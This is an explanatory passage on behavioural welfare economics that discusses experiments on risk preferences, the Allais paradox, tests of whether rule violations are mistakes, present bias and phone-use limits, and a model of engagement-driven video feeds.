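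Oprea found that the pattern of over- and underpaying was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, although a mirror has no probabilities to overweight. The apparent aversion to losses was 80% as strong. People who showed these patterns strongly with lotteries tended to do so with mirrors too (correlation 0.62), and only 14% showed them with lotteries alone. Simplifying the arithmetic made little difference. Oprea suggests that people find it tiring to work out what a scattered set of payments is worth, so they make a rough guess, with or without risk. If so, helpers should not treat the tastes that prospect theory describes as part of anyone's welfare.

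Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment*, reanalysed the data and attributed the results to a confusing experiment. Three-quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the remaining quarter, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Uri Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants valued 10% of $25 more than 90% of it, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

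Simonsohn also points out that careless answers can produce the pattern prospect theory predicts. Someone who names amounts between $0 and $25 at random will say $12.50 on average, which is far too much for a 10% chance of $25 and far too little for a 90% chance. This is true whether the boxes are a lottery or a mirror. Since a person who is careless about one is likely to be careless about the other, carelessness would also explain part of the correlation between lottery and mirror answers.

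Oprea (2025) replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the comprehension questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that people's error rate fell sharply as they answered them. Oprea also objected to the use of medians. Even among people who made no comprehension errors, the average mirror valuation was wrong in the direction prospect theory predicts, and about three-quarters of the wrong valuations were errors in that direction.

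Both sides can be right about the numbers. If 60 people in 100 value a mirror correctly, 30 err in one direction and 10 in the other, the median error is zero but the average error may not be. A nonzero average is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because random guessing can also produce one. The right answer for 10% of $25 is $2.50, so on a scale from $0 to $25 there is nine times as much room to guess too high as too low. Choices between two options would avoid this problem, because random answers would split evenly between the options. The evidence from such choices conflicts. Data Colada reports an experiment by George Wu in which people treated lotteries and mirrors quite differently, while Oprea cites one by Ferdinand Vieider in which people treated them almost identically.

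Bernheim and colleagues attribute much of the resemblance to people mistaking the riskless tasks for gambles. In their main experiment, when people described a riskless task as risky, they picked the "safe" option 71% of the time and showed a common ratio effect of 23 points. When they saw that it was riskless, the figures were 53% and 4 points, close to the 50% and 0 points expected from someone who makes no systematic errors. Those who misread the task were applying their ordinary dislike of risk to it, so their mistake casts no doubt on their dislike of real risks.

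They then repeated the comparison with 1,200 people in a format modelled on Oprea's. People picked the "safe" option 53% of the time in riskless tasks, which carried a prominent reminder that they involved no risk, and 76% of the time in risky ones. Their main experiment also gives some reason to doubt that Oprea's training questions removed the confusion. People who got similar practice questions wrong were still more likely to misread the later tasks, even after seeing the correct answers.

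A little of the resemblance remained even among people who knew there was no risk. In another experiment, participants chose the larger of two amounts 93% of the time when they could read it and had to calculate the smaller one, but 84% of the time when they could read the smaller one and had to calculate the larger. They seem to dislike relying on their own arithmetic, much as they dislike relying on a draw from a bag.

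So the matching test does not show that small-stakes risk aversion is an error. It may still be one, because the test of understanding missed a quarter of the errors in tasks much easier than gambles. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that nobody yet has a reliable way of detecting the errors that test misses.

Inconsistency is another uncertain sign of a mistake. People often choose the safer of two gambles and then name a higher price for the riskier one. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, show that this can happen even if everyone's preferences are stable. If everyone slightly prefers the safer gamble but sometimes slips, and slips more often when naming prices, 90% might choose it while only 60% price it higher. They could statistically rule out stable preferences in at most a fifth of 323 earlier experiments. When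 they had both choices and prices from the same people, and assumed that tastes and slips follow bell curves, they rejected stability in about 80% of the groups of experiments they tested. Preferences may therefore really change between choosing and pricing, but a helper who sees only that a client's answers differ cannot tell such a change from a slip.

### Working out the error and the preference together

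Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, who used the example of the woman with the cake to show the limits of choice data, also proposed a way to learn more from such data in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008). They suggest starting with choices where a person's preferences are obvious, so that the choices reveal what the person believes. The researcher then compares those beliefs with the facts and uses any error to interpret choices where the preferences are not obvious.

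*Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* gives the example of a woman betting on a fair coin. She can choose a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, worth $105 on average, or one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails, worth $102.50. She takes the first bet if she has seen no flips, but switches to the second, which pays more on tails, if she has just seen three heads in a row. After three tails, she similarly accepts a lower average payoff to bet on heads.

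We can safely assume that she likes a dollar equally well whichever way the coin lands, so she must believe that tails is more likely after a run of heads, which is the gambler's fallacy.

The same test can be run with bets that pay in fruit. After three heads, she turns down a bet that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails, and chooses one that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails. She expects tails, so she thinks she is choosing four oranges over five apples, though someone who saw only the choice might think she wants less fruit. After three tails, she again gives up a piece of fruit to get oranges on the side she expects. She likes oranges better, and a helper should give her oranges, even though the bet she chose was a bad way to get them.

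Knowing about the error also helps in deciding which options to give her. Suppose that after the three heads she could bet either on that coin, at the odds above, or on a new coin with the lower payoff in each bet reduced by a dollar. She might well pick the old coin, because it pays more and she thinks she knows how it will land. But she would then take the bet worth $102.50, whereas with the new coin she would take the one worth $104.50, so the helper should give her the new coin.

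One could instead say that she has an unusual preference for betting on tails after heads. Kőszegi and Rabin admit that no choice she makes could refute this, but they reject it because it explains so little. We can't infer which fruit she likes from a taste for betting money on change, but the gambler's fallacy explains both her bets for money and her choices involving fruit, and we can use it to predict how she will behave at a roulette table. This seems to be the right way to decide between a mistake and an unusual preference when the facts allow it, though it relies on judgment about which explanation is more natural.

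The method also works for beliefs about oneself. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a study in which people addicted to heroin put a money value on a future dose of a substitute drug. Those who had just had a dose valued the future one at significantly less than those in withdrawal, although all were experienced users and the future situation was the same. At least one group was misjudging how much it would want the drug. If long-term users get this wrong, a sixteen-year-old trying a first cigarette probably does too.

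In other cases, a mistake and an unusual preference explain the choices equally well. Someone who would be happier with no sweets in the house but keeps buying them may wrongly expect to resist them, or may correctly expect to eat them but hate the thought of having to ban them. Kőszegi and Rabin say that in simple settings nobody can tell these two people apart by their choices.

### When the diagnosis is used to overrule someone

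Bernheim and colleagues worry more about tests that wrongly flag sound choices than about tests that miss mistakes. Another test may still catch a missed mistake, but when a sound choice is wrongly flagged, the analyst throws away good evidence of what the person wants. Running more tests adds to this loss. Three independent tests that each wrongly flag 10% of sound choices will together flag 27% of them.

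They were not very worried about false alarms from the test of understanding, because someone who misread the options and still chose well was probably lucky. That is reasonable if the analyst only means to ignore the choice, but reversing it risks turning a right choice into a wrong one. In the riskless tasks, 65% of the choices people made with an incorrect table were still right, so a helper who reversed all of them would have spoiled 65 choices for every 35 corrected. The helper could at least have checked which amount was larger in those tasks. A real gamble has no correct answer to look up, and a cautious client whom a helper wrongly overrules cannot prove that the caution was genuine.

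A helper should need stronger evidence of a mistake to restrict someone's choice than to inform it. Telling a shopper what is in the own-label painkiller takes only a few seconds of her time if she already knew, and she can still buy the brand. Taking the brand off the shelf would also stop people who had good reasons for buying it. Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky made a similar distinction in 2015, after two experiments that gave shoppers information about the running costs of light bulbs. They concluded that a moderate subsidy for efficient bulbs might make people better off, but that poor information and inattention were not enough to justify banning the less efficient ones.

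## Choices that break the rules of expected utility

A shopper who learns what is in the own-label painkiller can act on a fact she lacked. Other people know every fact about their options and still choose in a way that no set of utilities can explain. Most people would rather have 3,000 for certain than an 80% chance of 4,000. Most would also rather have a 20% chance of 4,000 than a 25% chance of 3,000. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, then under expected utility theory these two choices mean

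u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000)

0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000).

Multiplying the second line by four gives 0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first. No utility function u satisfies both lines, so risk aversion doesn't explain these choices.

This is the common ratio effect again, one version of a paradox named after the French economist Maurice Allais. People here break a rule called independence. Someone who prefers A to B should also prefer a one-in-four chance of A to a one-in-four chance of B, and the same holds for any other probability, as long as the two gambles are otherwise the same. A 25% chance of 3,000 is a one-in-four chance of the certain 3,000, and a 20% chance of 4,000 is a one-in-four chance of the 80% gamble.

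To see the appeal of the rule, imagine a raffle in which one entrant in four wins a choice between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. The organisers ask a woman to write on her ticket which prize she will take if she wins. She is choosing between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, so if she is like most people, she writes down the gamble. If she then wins, she will want the certain 3,000 and wish she had chosen it, even though she always knew that her choice would matter only if she won. A friend who had filled in the ticket according to her preference at the time would have got her the prize she doesn't want.

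### Savage changes his mind

In May 1952 Leonard Savage presented his axioms for expected utility at a conference in Paris. Over lunch Allais asked him to choose between two gambles, and then between two others. In the first pair, Gamble 1 paid $500,000 for certain, while Gamble 2 gave a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second pair, Gamble 3 gave an 11% chance of $500,000, while Gamble 4 gave a 10% chance of $2,500,000. Savage chose Gambles 1 and 4, which violated one of his axioms.

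He later worked out what had happened by imagining a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

If one of tickets 12 to 100 comes up, Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same, and so do Gambles 3 and 4. Savage therefore ignored those tickets. On the other eleven, both choices are between a certain $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He preferred the certain $500,000, so he kept Gamble 1 and switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He wrote that by switching he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his first answer.

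Savage relied on what he called the sure-thing principle. A businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, should buy it without waiting for the result. This is hard to disagree with. But Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, point out that Savage explained how he came to prefer Gamble 3 but not what had been wrong with preferring Gamble 4.

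Savage's own illustration has the same gap. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, bringing the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trifling. He then reflects that if he already had the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio, and decides he was about to make a mistake. As Dietrich and colleagues observe, $93.85 seems small next to the price of a car and large next to nothing, and Savage gives no reason for trusting the second comparison over the first. In Allais's wording, Gamble 4 raises the chance of getting nothing from 89% to 90%, which hardly seems to matter, while the table draws attention to ticket 1, which turns a certain $500,000 into a risk.

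Savage could instead have restored consistency by deciding that one ticket in a hundred was a trifle in both choices, keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. This would have satisfied his axiom just as well, but he would have treated his preference for Gamble 1, rather than Gamble 4, as the error.

### Advising someone who does not change

Suppose a client understands Savage's reasoning and still wants the certain 3,000 in one choice and the 20% chance of 4,000 in the other. A helper who insists on expected utility has to overrule one of these preferences. As with the cycle of tea, coffee and cocoa, the inconsistency doesn't show which one.

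In 2010 the decision theorist Itzhak Gilboa proposed a test of rationality that would let the client decide. His definition, quoted by Dietrich and colleagues, counts behaviour as rational for a person who does not wish to change it "when confronted with the analysis of her behaviour". By this test, a client who keeps Savage's first answer is rational, though the answer was irrational for Savage, who changed it. If most people changed their choices after hearing the theory, Gilboa thinks it would be reasonable to "preach" it to them.

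This test is attractive for a helper because it makes the client's own judgment the standard. But, as Gilboa recognises, it counts a person as rational even if they keep a choice only because they could not follow the explanation. The result may also depend on which analysis the helper presents. Savage heard an argument for his axiom, but there are also arguments against it, the best known of which is based on regret.

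*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which regret could lead someone to break an even more basic rule than independence. A computer draws one number from 1 to 100, which determines what each of two lotteries pays.

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

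Each lottery has a 20% chance of €30. Lottery 1 also has a 42% chance of €9, compared with 38% for Lottery 2, so it is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more, and more likely to pay €9 or more. Economists say Lottery 1 dominates Lottery 2, and nearly all of them think a rational person would take it. Yet when Graham Loomes and colleagues offered 90 people a version with smaller stakes in 1992, 42% chose Lottery 2.

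A possible reason is in the last column, where someone who takes Lottery 1 has a 20% chance of winning nothing and knowing that Lottery 2 would have paid €30. The most that someone who takes Lottery 2 can miss out on is €21, in the second column. Suppose, for illustration, that missing out on some amount feels as bad as losing one cent times the square of the euros missed. Missing €30 then feels as bad as losing €9.00, missing €21 as bad as losing €4.41, and missing €9 as bad as losing €0.81. Lottery 1 pays €9.78 on average, or €7.83 after subtracting an average regret of €1.95. Lottery 2 pays €9.42 on average, or €8.20 after subtracting €1.22 of regret, so this person is better off with the dominated lottery. The result depends on regret growing faster than the amount missed. If regret were proportional to that amount, Lottery 1 would still be better.

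Regret could also explain the common ratio choices. Suppose u(4,000) = 1 and u(3,000) = 0.78. A 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.20 and a 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 0.195, so the person takes the chance of 4,000. An 80% chance of 4,000 would be worth 0.80, which is more than the 0.78 from a certain 3,000. But suppose that getting nothing after turning down a certain 3,000 has a utility of −0.2 rather than 0. The gamble is then worth 0.80 − 0.04 = 0.76, so the person takes the 3,000. In the first choice, a person who got nothing would probably have got nothing either way, so there is much less to regret.

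A defender of expected utility can reply that this person has not broken the theory, since "nothing" and "nothing, after turning down 3,000" are different outcomes. This reply rescues the choice by describing the options more finely, as with the tea drinker's cycle, and it raises the same question about which differences are worth caring about. Regret seems more worth caring about than most, because it is unpleasant and people do feel it. A helper might still be able to prevent it without giving up any money. Regret over Lottery 1 requires finding out what Lottery 2 would have paid, so if the client never learns the number, there is no reason to take Lottery 2. This won't work for someone who turns down an offer for their house and then hears what the neighbours got for theirs.

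### Asking people about the rules they broke

Whether people who violate the axioms are making mistakes by their own standards is partly an empirical question, and researchers began testing it in the 1960s. In a 1968 study, K. R. MacCrimmon talked with participants about the rules they had broken and let them change their choices. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's choices, showed them an argument against whatever they had chosen, and let them choose again. Breaking the rule was still the most common pattern afterwards. But the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical.

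Later researchers have used larger samples. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. Independence is hard to explain to someone who has never studied it, so the researchers broke it into six simpler rules. Under one of them, a two-stage gamble is worth the same as a one-stage gamble with the same overall chances. When a student's answers broke a rule, the researchers showed the student the two answers side by side and asked whether it made sense for them to be the same or different. The student could then change either answer, both or neither.

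Among the 237 students who came back for a second session a few weeks later, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of the possible cases to 8.4%, and cyclical preferences fell from 38.1% to 5.3%. Asking people to reconsider puts some pressure on them to change, so the researchers also asked about pairs of answers that were already consistent. Students revised only 1.9% of those, compared with 46% of the inconsistent ones. They seem to have been responding to the conflict between their answers rather than just to being asked to reconsider, although they could still have guessed that the researchers liked consistency.

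Reconsidering made the answers much less erratic without making students noticeably more or less cautious on average, which is useful for an adviser to know. It did not help with one of the six rules, which is, roughly, that people should ignore what might have happened instead. Students broke that rule as often after reconsidering as before, as one would expect if people think missed opportunities matter.

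In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 participants, mostly students, about the rules directly, before they had broken any. The researchers drew each rule as a diagram, with coloured circles for unspecified lotteries. Participants then said whether they wanted the rule to choose for them or would rather choose for themselves, with real money depending on the answer. On average, about 85% accepted each of six standard rules. To check that participants would not accept just any rule, the researchers also offered the opposite of each one, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C rather than A". Only about 10% accepted those.

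The participants then chose between lotteries and broke the rules they had accepted about as often as people who had not accepted them. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule and their choices on screen and could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. Of the 468 conflicts, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47%, dropped the rule in 13%, and kept both the rule and the choices that broke it in 37%.

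These averages hide large differences between rules.

| Rule | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Kept both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: choose the same way when the same choice comes up again | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: changing a payoff that two lotteries share does not change which is better | 55% | 0% | 41% |
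| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Independence, the rule that people break in the common ratio choices, is near the bottom. Savage broke branch independence in Paris, because Gambles 3 and 4 are the same as Gambles 1 and 2 except that tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing instead of the shared $500,000. The figure for branch independence rests on only 22 conflicts.

A follow-up that Nielsen and Rehbeck ran online with 500 people makes the case that breaking independence is a mistake look even weaker. Participants who broke independence after accepting it changed their choices 31% of the time and dropped the rule 24% of the time. Those who broke the opposite rule after accepting it changed their choices 31% of the time and dropped the rule 22% of the time, though hardly anyone would defend that rule. If people are as willing to change their choices to follow a silly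 rule as a sensible one, we can learn little from those changes about whether they find the sensible one convincing.

People who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were about as likely to drop independence (30%) as to change their choices (27%). Those who did badly were twice as likely to change their choices as to drop independence. This is a little surprising if breaking independence is a mistake that people correct when they reflect. Those who did badly may have been more willing to defer to a rule on the screen, or they may have made more mistakes initially.

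In 2024, Steven Humphrey and N.-Y. Kruse used Slovic and Tversky's method again, with 147 people and real money. Before reading any arguments, 60 people broke the sure-thing principle. Those 60 then read Savage's arguments, and the other 87 read Allais's. Afterwards, 61 people broke the principle, so the arguments seemed to have made no difference overall.

But many individuals had changed their minds. Of the 60 who started out breaking the principle, 32 obeyed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had obeyed it, 33 now broke it, 31 of them in the way Allais had defended. At first the violations were split about equally between the two directions, but after the arguments 50 of the 61 were of Allais's kind, which makes it hard to dismiss them all as carelessness.

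This is a problem for Gilboa's test. More than half of the people who broke the principle changed their choices after reading one analysis, and more than a third of those who obeyed it changed theirs after reading the opposite analysis. By that test, the first choices of everyone who switched were irrational, whether they had broken the principle or obeyed it. Each person read only one side. A helper who wants to know what a client would stand by ought to present both, since otherwise the helper's choice of argument may determine the answer.

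### Why the experiments disagree

Two studies in early 2026 re-examined the 2022 result. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, first reanalysed the original data one rule at a time to test whether people who had accepted a rule and broken it brought their choices into line more often than people who had accepted and broken its opposite. This was clearly true only for transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. They then tested the second of these rules in a new online experiment with 451 Americans. People who broke the rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for its opposite.

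On this evidence, people treat violations as mistakes for two of the six rules, and even for those two, they left most violations uncorrected in the new experiment. This doesn't show that people are happy to break the other four. People corrected 79% of their violations of consistency, for example, but hardly anyone accepted its opposite, which left too few cases for a useful comparison.

Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for the results on independence. One is that people reject the rule. The persistence of Allais's pattern after people hear arguments against it suggests this, and Humphrey and Kruse (2025) also found that violations persisted. The other is that independence involves lotteries mixed with other lotteries, so people may fail to see that they have broken it even when someone points out the conflict. Someone who rejects the rule needs no correction, but someone who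 can't follow it may need a better explanation, or a helper who applies it for them. The data do not show which explanation is right.

Herweg and colleagues redesigned the experiment because they suspected the original had favoured the rules. They ran it in Bonn with 237 people and tested four rules: transitivity, dominance, branch independence, and a version of consistency that requires people to treat lotteries alike if they offer the same chances of the same payoffs. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and changing their choices to fit it, and as intentional if the person ended up not accepting the rule and still breaking it. About 240 cases fitted one of these definitions, and roughly 70% of those were intentional.

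Several changes could have produced this reversal. The 2022 participants saw each standard rule in a set that also contained its opposite and some meaningless rules, which may have made the standard ones look wise by comparison. The Bonn participants saw only the standard rules and accepted them 61% of the time on average. They accepted branch independence only 40% of the time, compared with 82% in the earlier study. The researchers also replaced the term "decision rule" with "choice assistant" and stopped telling people that their choices were "inconsistent".

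They also let people reconsider all their choices bearing on a rule together, whether or not they had broken it. A person who sees that they have broken a rule twice in the same way may conclude that they don't believe in it, whereas someone who sees the two violations on separate screens is more likely to see each as a mistake. The lotteries in Bonn, unlike those in the earlier study, also gave participants a reason to break the rules, because they could see which payoffs went together and so how much they might regret their choices.

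Herweg and colleagues tested two of the differences. The way they displayed the lotteries mattered little for three of the rules. When they gave another 112 people the same lotteries in the 2022 format, which hides how the payoffs line up, between 71% and 87% of the clear violations were still intentional. Whom they counted mattered much more. The 2022 analysis had covered only people who accepted a rule at the start, which leaves out anyone who disliked the rule from the beginning and went on to break it. Applying the same restriction to the Bonn data lowers the intentional share for every rule.

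| Rule | Intentional share, everyone | Intentional share, only those who first accepted the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

Leaving out the people who rejected a rule does seem to bias the answer towards mistakes, but counting them the way the Bonn study does creates a bias in the other direction. In about 70% of the intentional cases, the person had turned the rule down at the start and never changed their mind. Turning it down meant only that they would rather choose for themselves than let the rule choose for them, a common wish that need not involve any objection to the rule. Someone who declined it for that reason, broke it by accident, and was too tired to revise anything an hour later would count as an intentional violator. Herweg and colleagues answer that people changed their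 minds about the rule far more often in the intentional cases than in the mistaken ones (29% against 3%). That shows that some of the violations were deliberate, but not whether the true share is nearer 70% or 40%.

The way a choice is displayed affects whether people follow dominance more than it affects whether they follow the other rules. When the payoffs were lined up, as in the table of Lotteries 1 and 2, 52% of participants broke dominance at least once. When each lottery's payoffs and chances were simply listed, none of the 112 did. The list may have removed the thought of regret by hiding how the payoffs lined up, or it may just have made the better lottery obvious. Both explanations are probably right for some people, since people said that about half of their clear violations were mistakes. A helper can find out which applies to a given client by showing the choice both ways. A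 client who sees that Lottery 1 has the better chances but still fears missing the €30 has a reason for choosing Lottery 2, while a client who hadn't noticed the better chances does not.

### Correcting a client's utilities

Decision analysts meet this problem whenever they measure a client's utilities, because they do it by asking about gambles. The client described earlier said that an even chance of 0 or 1,000 was worth exactly 400 for certain, and the analyst concluded that u(400) = 0.5, on a scale where u(1,000) = 1. That follows only if the client treats a 50% chance as 50%. According to prospect theory, most people do not. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992 that the typical person treats it as about 42%.

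Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed in 2001 that analysts should correct for such biases. The analyst uses prospect theory to interpret the client's answers, since it describes better how people answer, and then uses expected utility to decide what to recommend. With the correction, the client's answer means that u(400) = 0.42. Suppose that the client now has to choose between a 90% chance of 400 and a 40% chance of 1,000. Without the correction the expected utilities are

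0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.40,

so the analyst recommends the 90% chance of 400. With it, the first figure falls to 0.9 × 0.42 = 0.38, and the analyst recommends the 40% chance of 1,000.

The argument for correcting the number is that it otherwise mixes how much the client values 400 with how the client reacts to chances. An analyst who ignores the client's reaction to chances will overstate how much the client values 400 and repeat the mistake in every later recommendation. If a patient's answers about risky operations make a moderate disability look more bearable than the patient finds it, a doctor could recommend the wrong treatment.

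The argument against the 2001 proposal is that its correction assumes what the experiments have failed to establish. Dietrich and colleagues group it with theories which suppose that people have consistent underlying preferences, but that psychological errors distort these when they choose. To justify removing a distortion, they argue, an economist has to identify an error that the person would recognise as one, and showing that a choice breaks an axiom isn't enough. The client may have said 400 because they would be miserable if they turned down sure money and came away with nothing. In that case the analyst has removed something the client cares about. The tests of understanding, confidence and matching choices do not settle whether such answers are errors, since they gave conflicting results on the same kinds of gamble.

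A correction based on averages can also be wrong for a particular client. If the client treats 50% as 50%, the first calculation was right, and the correction leads them away from the better option.

Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that an adviser could make some people better off by giving them an option that satisfies independence, even though they would not have chosen it. This may be true for a client who wants to follow that rule and would change the choice after seeing the conflict. In their laboratory data, that describes about a third of the conflicts over independence. An adviser who can talk to the client doesn't have to guess. The adviser can show both calculations, explain what the correction assumes, and ask whether the client had been worried about the chances or about how it would feel to lose. A health service that sets policy from survey answers can't ask its future patients,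 but it could ask the people who answer the survey and apply the correction only if most of them say they had misjudged the chances.

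## Temptation and feeds that learn from clicks

A person's answer can also depend on when the helper asks. On Monday a woman decides to put her phone down at eleven the next night and go to sleep. At eleven on Tuesday she starts watching videos and watches until midnight, and on Wednesday she is tired and annoyed with herself. She knew as much about videos and sleep on Monday as on Tuesday, so no new fact explains the change.

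Economists often explain such cases by present bias, which means giving extra weight to whatever happens now. A common formula, which David Laibson used in 1997, values a course of action at

U = u<sub>0</sub> + β(δu<sub>1</sub> + δ²u<sub>2</sub> + δ³u<sub>3</sub> + …).

Here u<sub>0</sub> is how good today is, u<sub>1</sub> is how good tomorrow is, and so on. The number δ measures ordinary patience and shrinks each day's value a little more the further off it is. The number β shrinks the value of every day after today by the same proportion and equals 1 for someone with no present bias.

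Suppose an hour of scrolling gives a user pleasure worth 6 at the time and tiredness worth −8 the next day, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. On Tuesday night she values the hour at 6 − 0.5 × 8 = 2, so she scrolls. On Monday, when both the pleasure and the tiredness were still to come, she valued the same hour at 0.5 × (6 − 8) = −1.

Ordinary impatience would not produce this reversal. If β were 1 and δ were 0.7, the hour would be worth 6 − 0.7 × 8 = 0.4 on Tuesday and 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 on Monday. She would plan to scroll and then do it, so a helper would have no conflict to settle.

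### Monday's plan or Tuesday's choice

A helper who follows Tuesday's choice will find her more videos, while one who follows Monday's will lock the phone at eleven. Most writers on the subject favor Monday's choice, the choice of what they call the planning self. On Monday she discounts the pleasure and the tiredness equally, so she compares them fairly, and she would have chosen the same on Sunday or the Friday before.

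This is a good argument, but it doesn't show that the plan is always right, because she made the plan without knowing what Tuesday would be like. If a friend whose marriage has just ended messages her at eleven, an hour on the phone might be worth 15 instead of 6. People who are calm may also misjudge how much they will want something later. This is one explanation for why the heroin users who had just had a dose valued a future one less.

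Some plans are also bad. A man might resolve every Monday to work through the weekend, then take his children swimming every Saturday instead. Under the formula, the swimming can count as a lapse, since he enjoys it now and his work suffers later, but a helper who held him to his resolution would probably harm him.

Her regret on Wednesday isn't conclusive either, because by then the pleasure is over and only the tiredness is left. She might regret the hour even if it was well worth it.

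### Paying for a lock

People have no reason to restrict their later choices if they think those choices will be as good as their plans. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tested whether people want such restrictions. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set daily time limits. These limits took effect the next day, and most of the group could not immediately override them.

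Nobody paid the participants to set limits, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept using those limits into the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks.

The researchers also offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Scrolling therefore seems to be partly a habit, where using the apps today makes people want to use them more tomorrow. A helper who learns from someone's past clicks learns partly from the effects of earlier clicks.

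The researchers put the two results into a model and estimated that poor self-control accounts for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. This estimate is higher than the 22 minutes that the limits removed, because using the apps less also weakens the habit over time. But the model counts any use that people would not have chosen in advance as excess. This assumes that their earlier judgment is the right one, so the estimate can't be used as evidence for that judgment.

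Participants' reports of how they felt are better evidence, and they slightly favour the plan. People paid to cut down scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being, mainly because they reported better concentration. Their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. The limits alone raised the index by 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

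People also differ widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that poor self-control adds less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. Locking everyone's phone at eleven would therefore restrict many people who have little to gain from it.

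Even people who scroll too much may be better off with the apps than without them. The brief estimates that poor self-control costs American users a total of about $20 billion a year, while estimates of what a single platform is worth to its users range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. These figures are rough. The participants were volunteers recruited through online advertisements early in the pandemic, before short videos became so common, and they had guidance in the surveys on setting their limits.

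A lock also has to allow for exceptions, such as replying to a friend who messages at eleven. Allcott and colleagues call this the trade-off between commitment and flexibility. To study it, they let some participants extend a limit at once, made others wait two, five or twenty minutes, and did not let others extend it at all.

The delay may let people choose again without the temptation. Suppose that waiting twenty minutes is enough to make the scrolling feel like a future event. The ordinary hour is then worth 0.5 × (6 − 8) = −1, so the woman goes to sleep. The hour with her friend is worth 0.5 × (15 − 8) = 3.5, so she waits and then talks. The delay works only if the temptation fades that quickly, and the right length is still an open question.

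### The host who keeps refilling the crisps

A company that runs a video feed sees that the woman watched until midnight, but it usually knows nothing about Monday's plan. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that even a company that cared only about its users' welfare could mistakenly keep them watching when it isn't good for them. People often blame advertising, which gives companies a reason to keep users watching regardless of their welfare.

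They compare such a company to the host of a party. A guest finishes a bowl of crisps, and the host, wanting to please, refills it. The guest finishes that one too and goes home wishing they had eaten less. The host took the empty bowl as a sign that the guest wanted more, which would probably have been right if the bowl had held salad.

In their model, a person looks at one item after another, and two systems determine whether they continue. The impulsive system reacts to the item they have just seen. If the item appeals to it, they go on to the next without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective system decides, taking into account that the impulsive system may take over again later. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective system's preferences are the measure of welfare, so the objections to always following Monday's plan apply here too.

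Four numbers describe the person's situation:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p, or moreishness | The chance that an item appeals to the impulsive system |
| q, or span | The chance, after each item, that the person still has a use for another |
| v, or value | How much an item is worth on average while the person still has a use for it |
| W | What the person could have gained by doing something else in that time |

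A visit has two phases. In the first, the person is still getting something out of the feed. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each one leaves them better off by v − W. In the second, they have had enough but keep going for as long as the items appeal to the impulsive system. That adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which wastes time worth W. So, for someone who visits,

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

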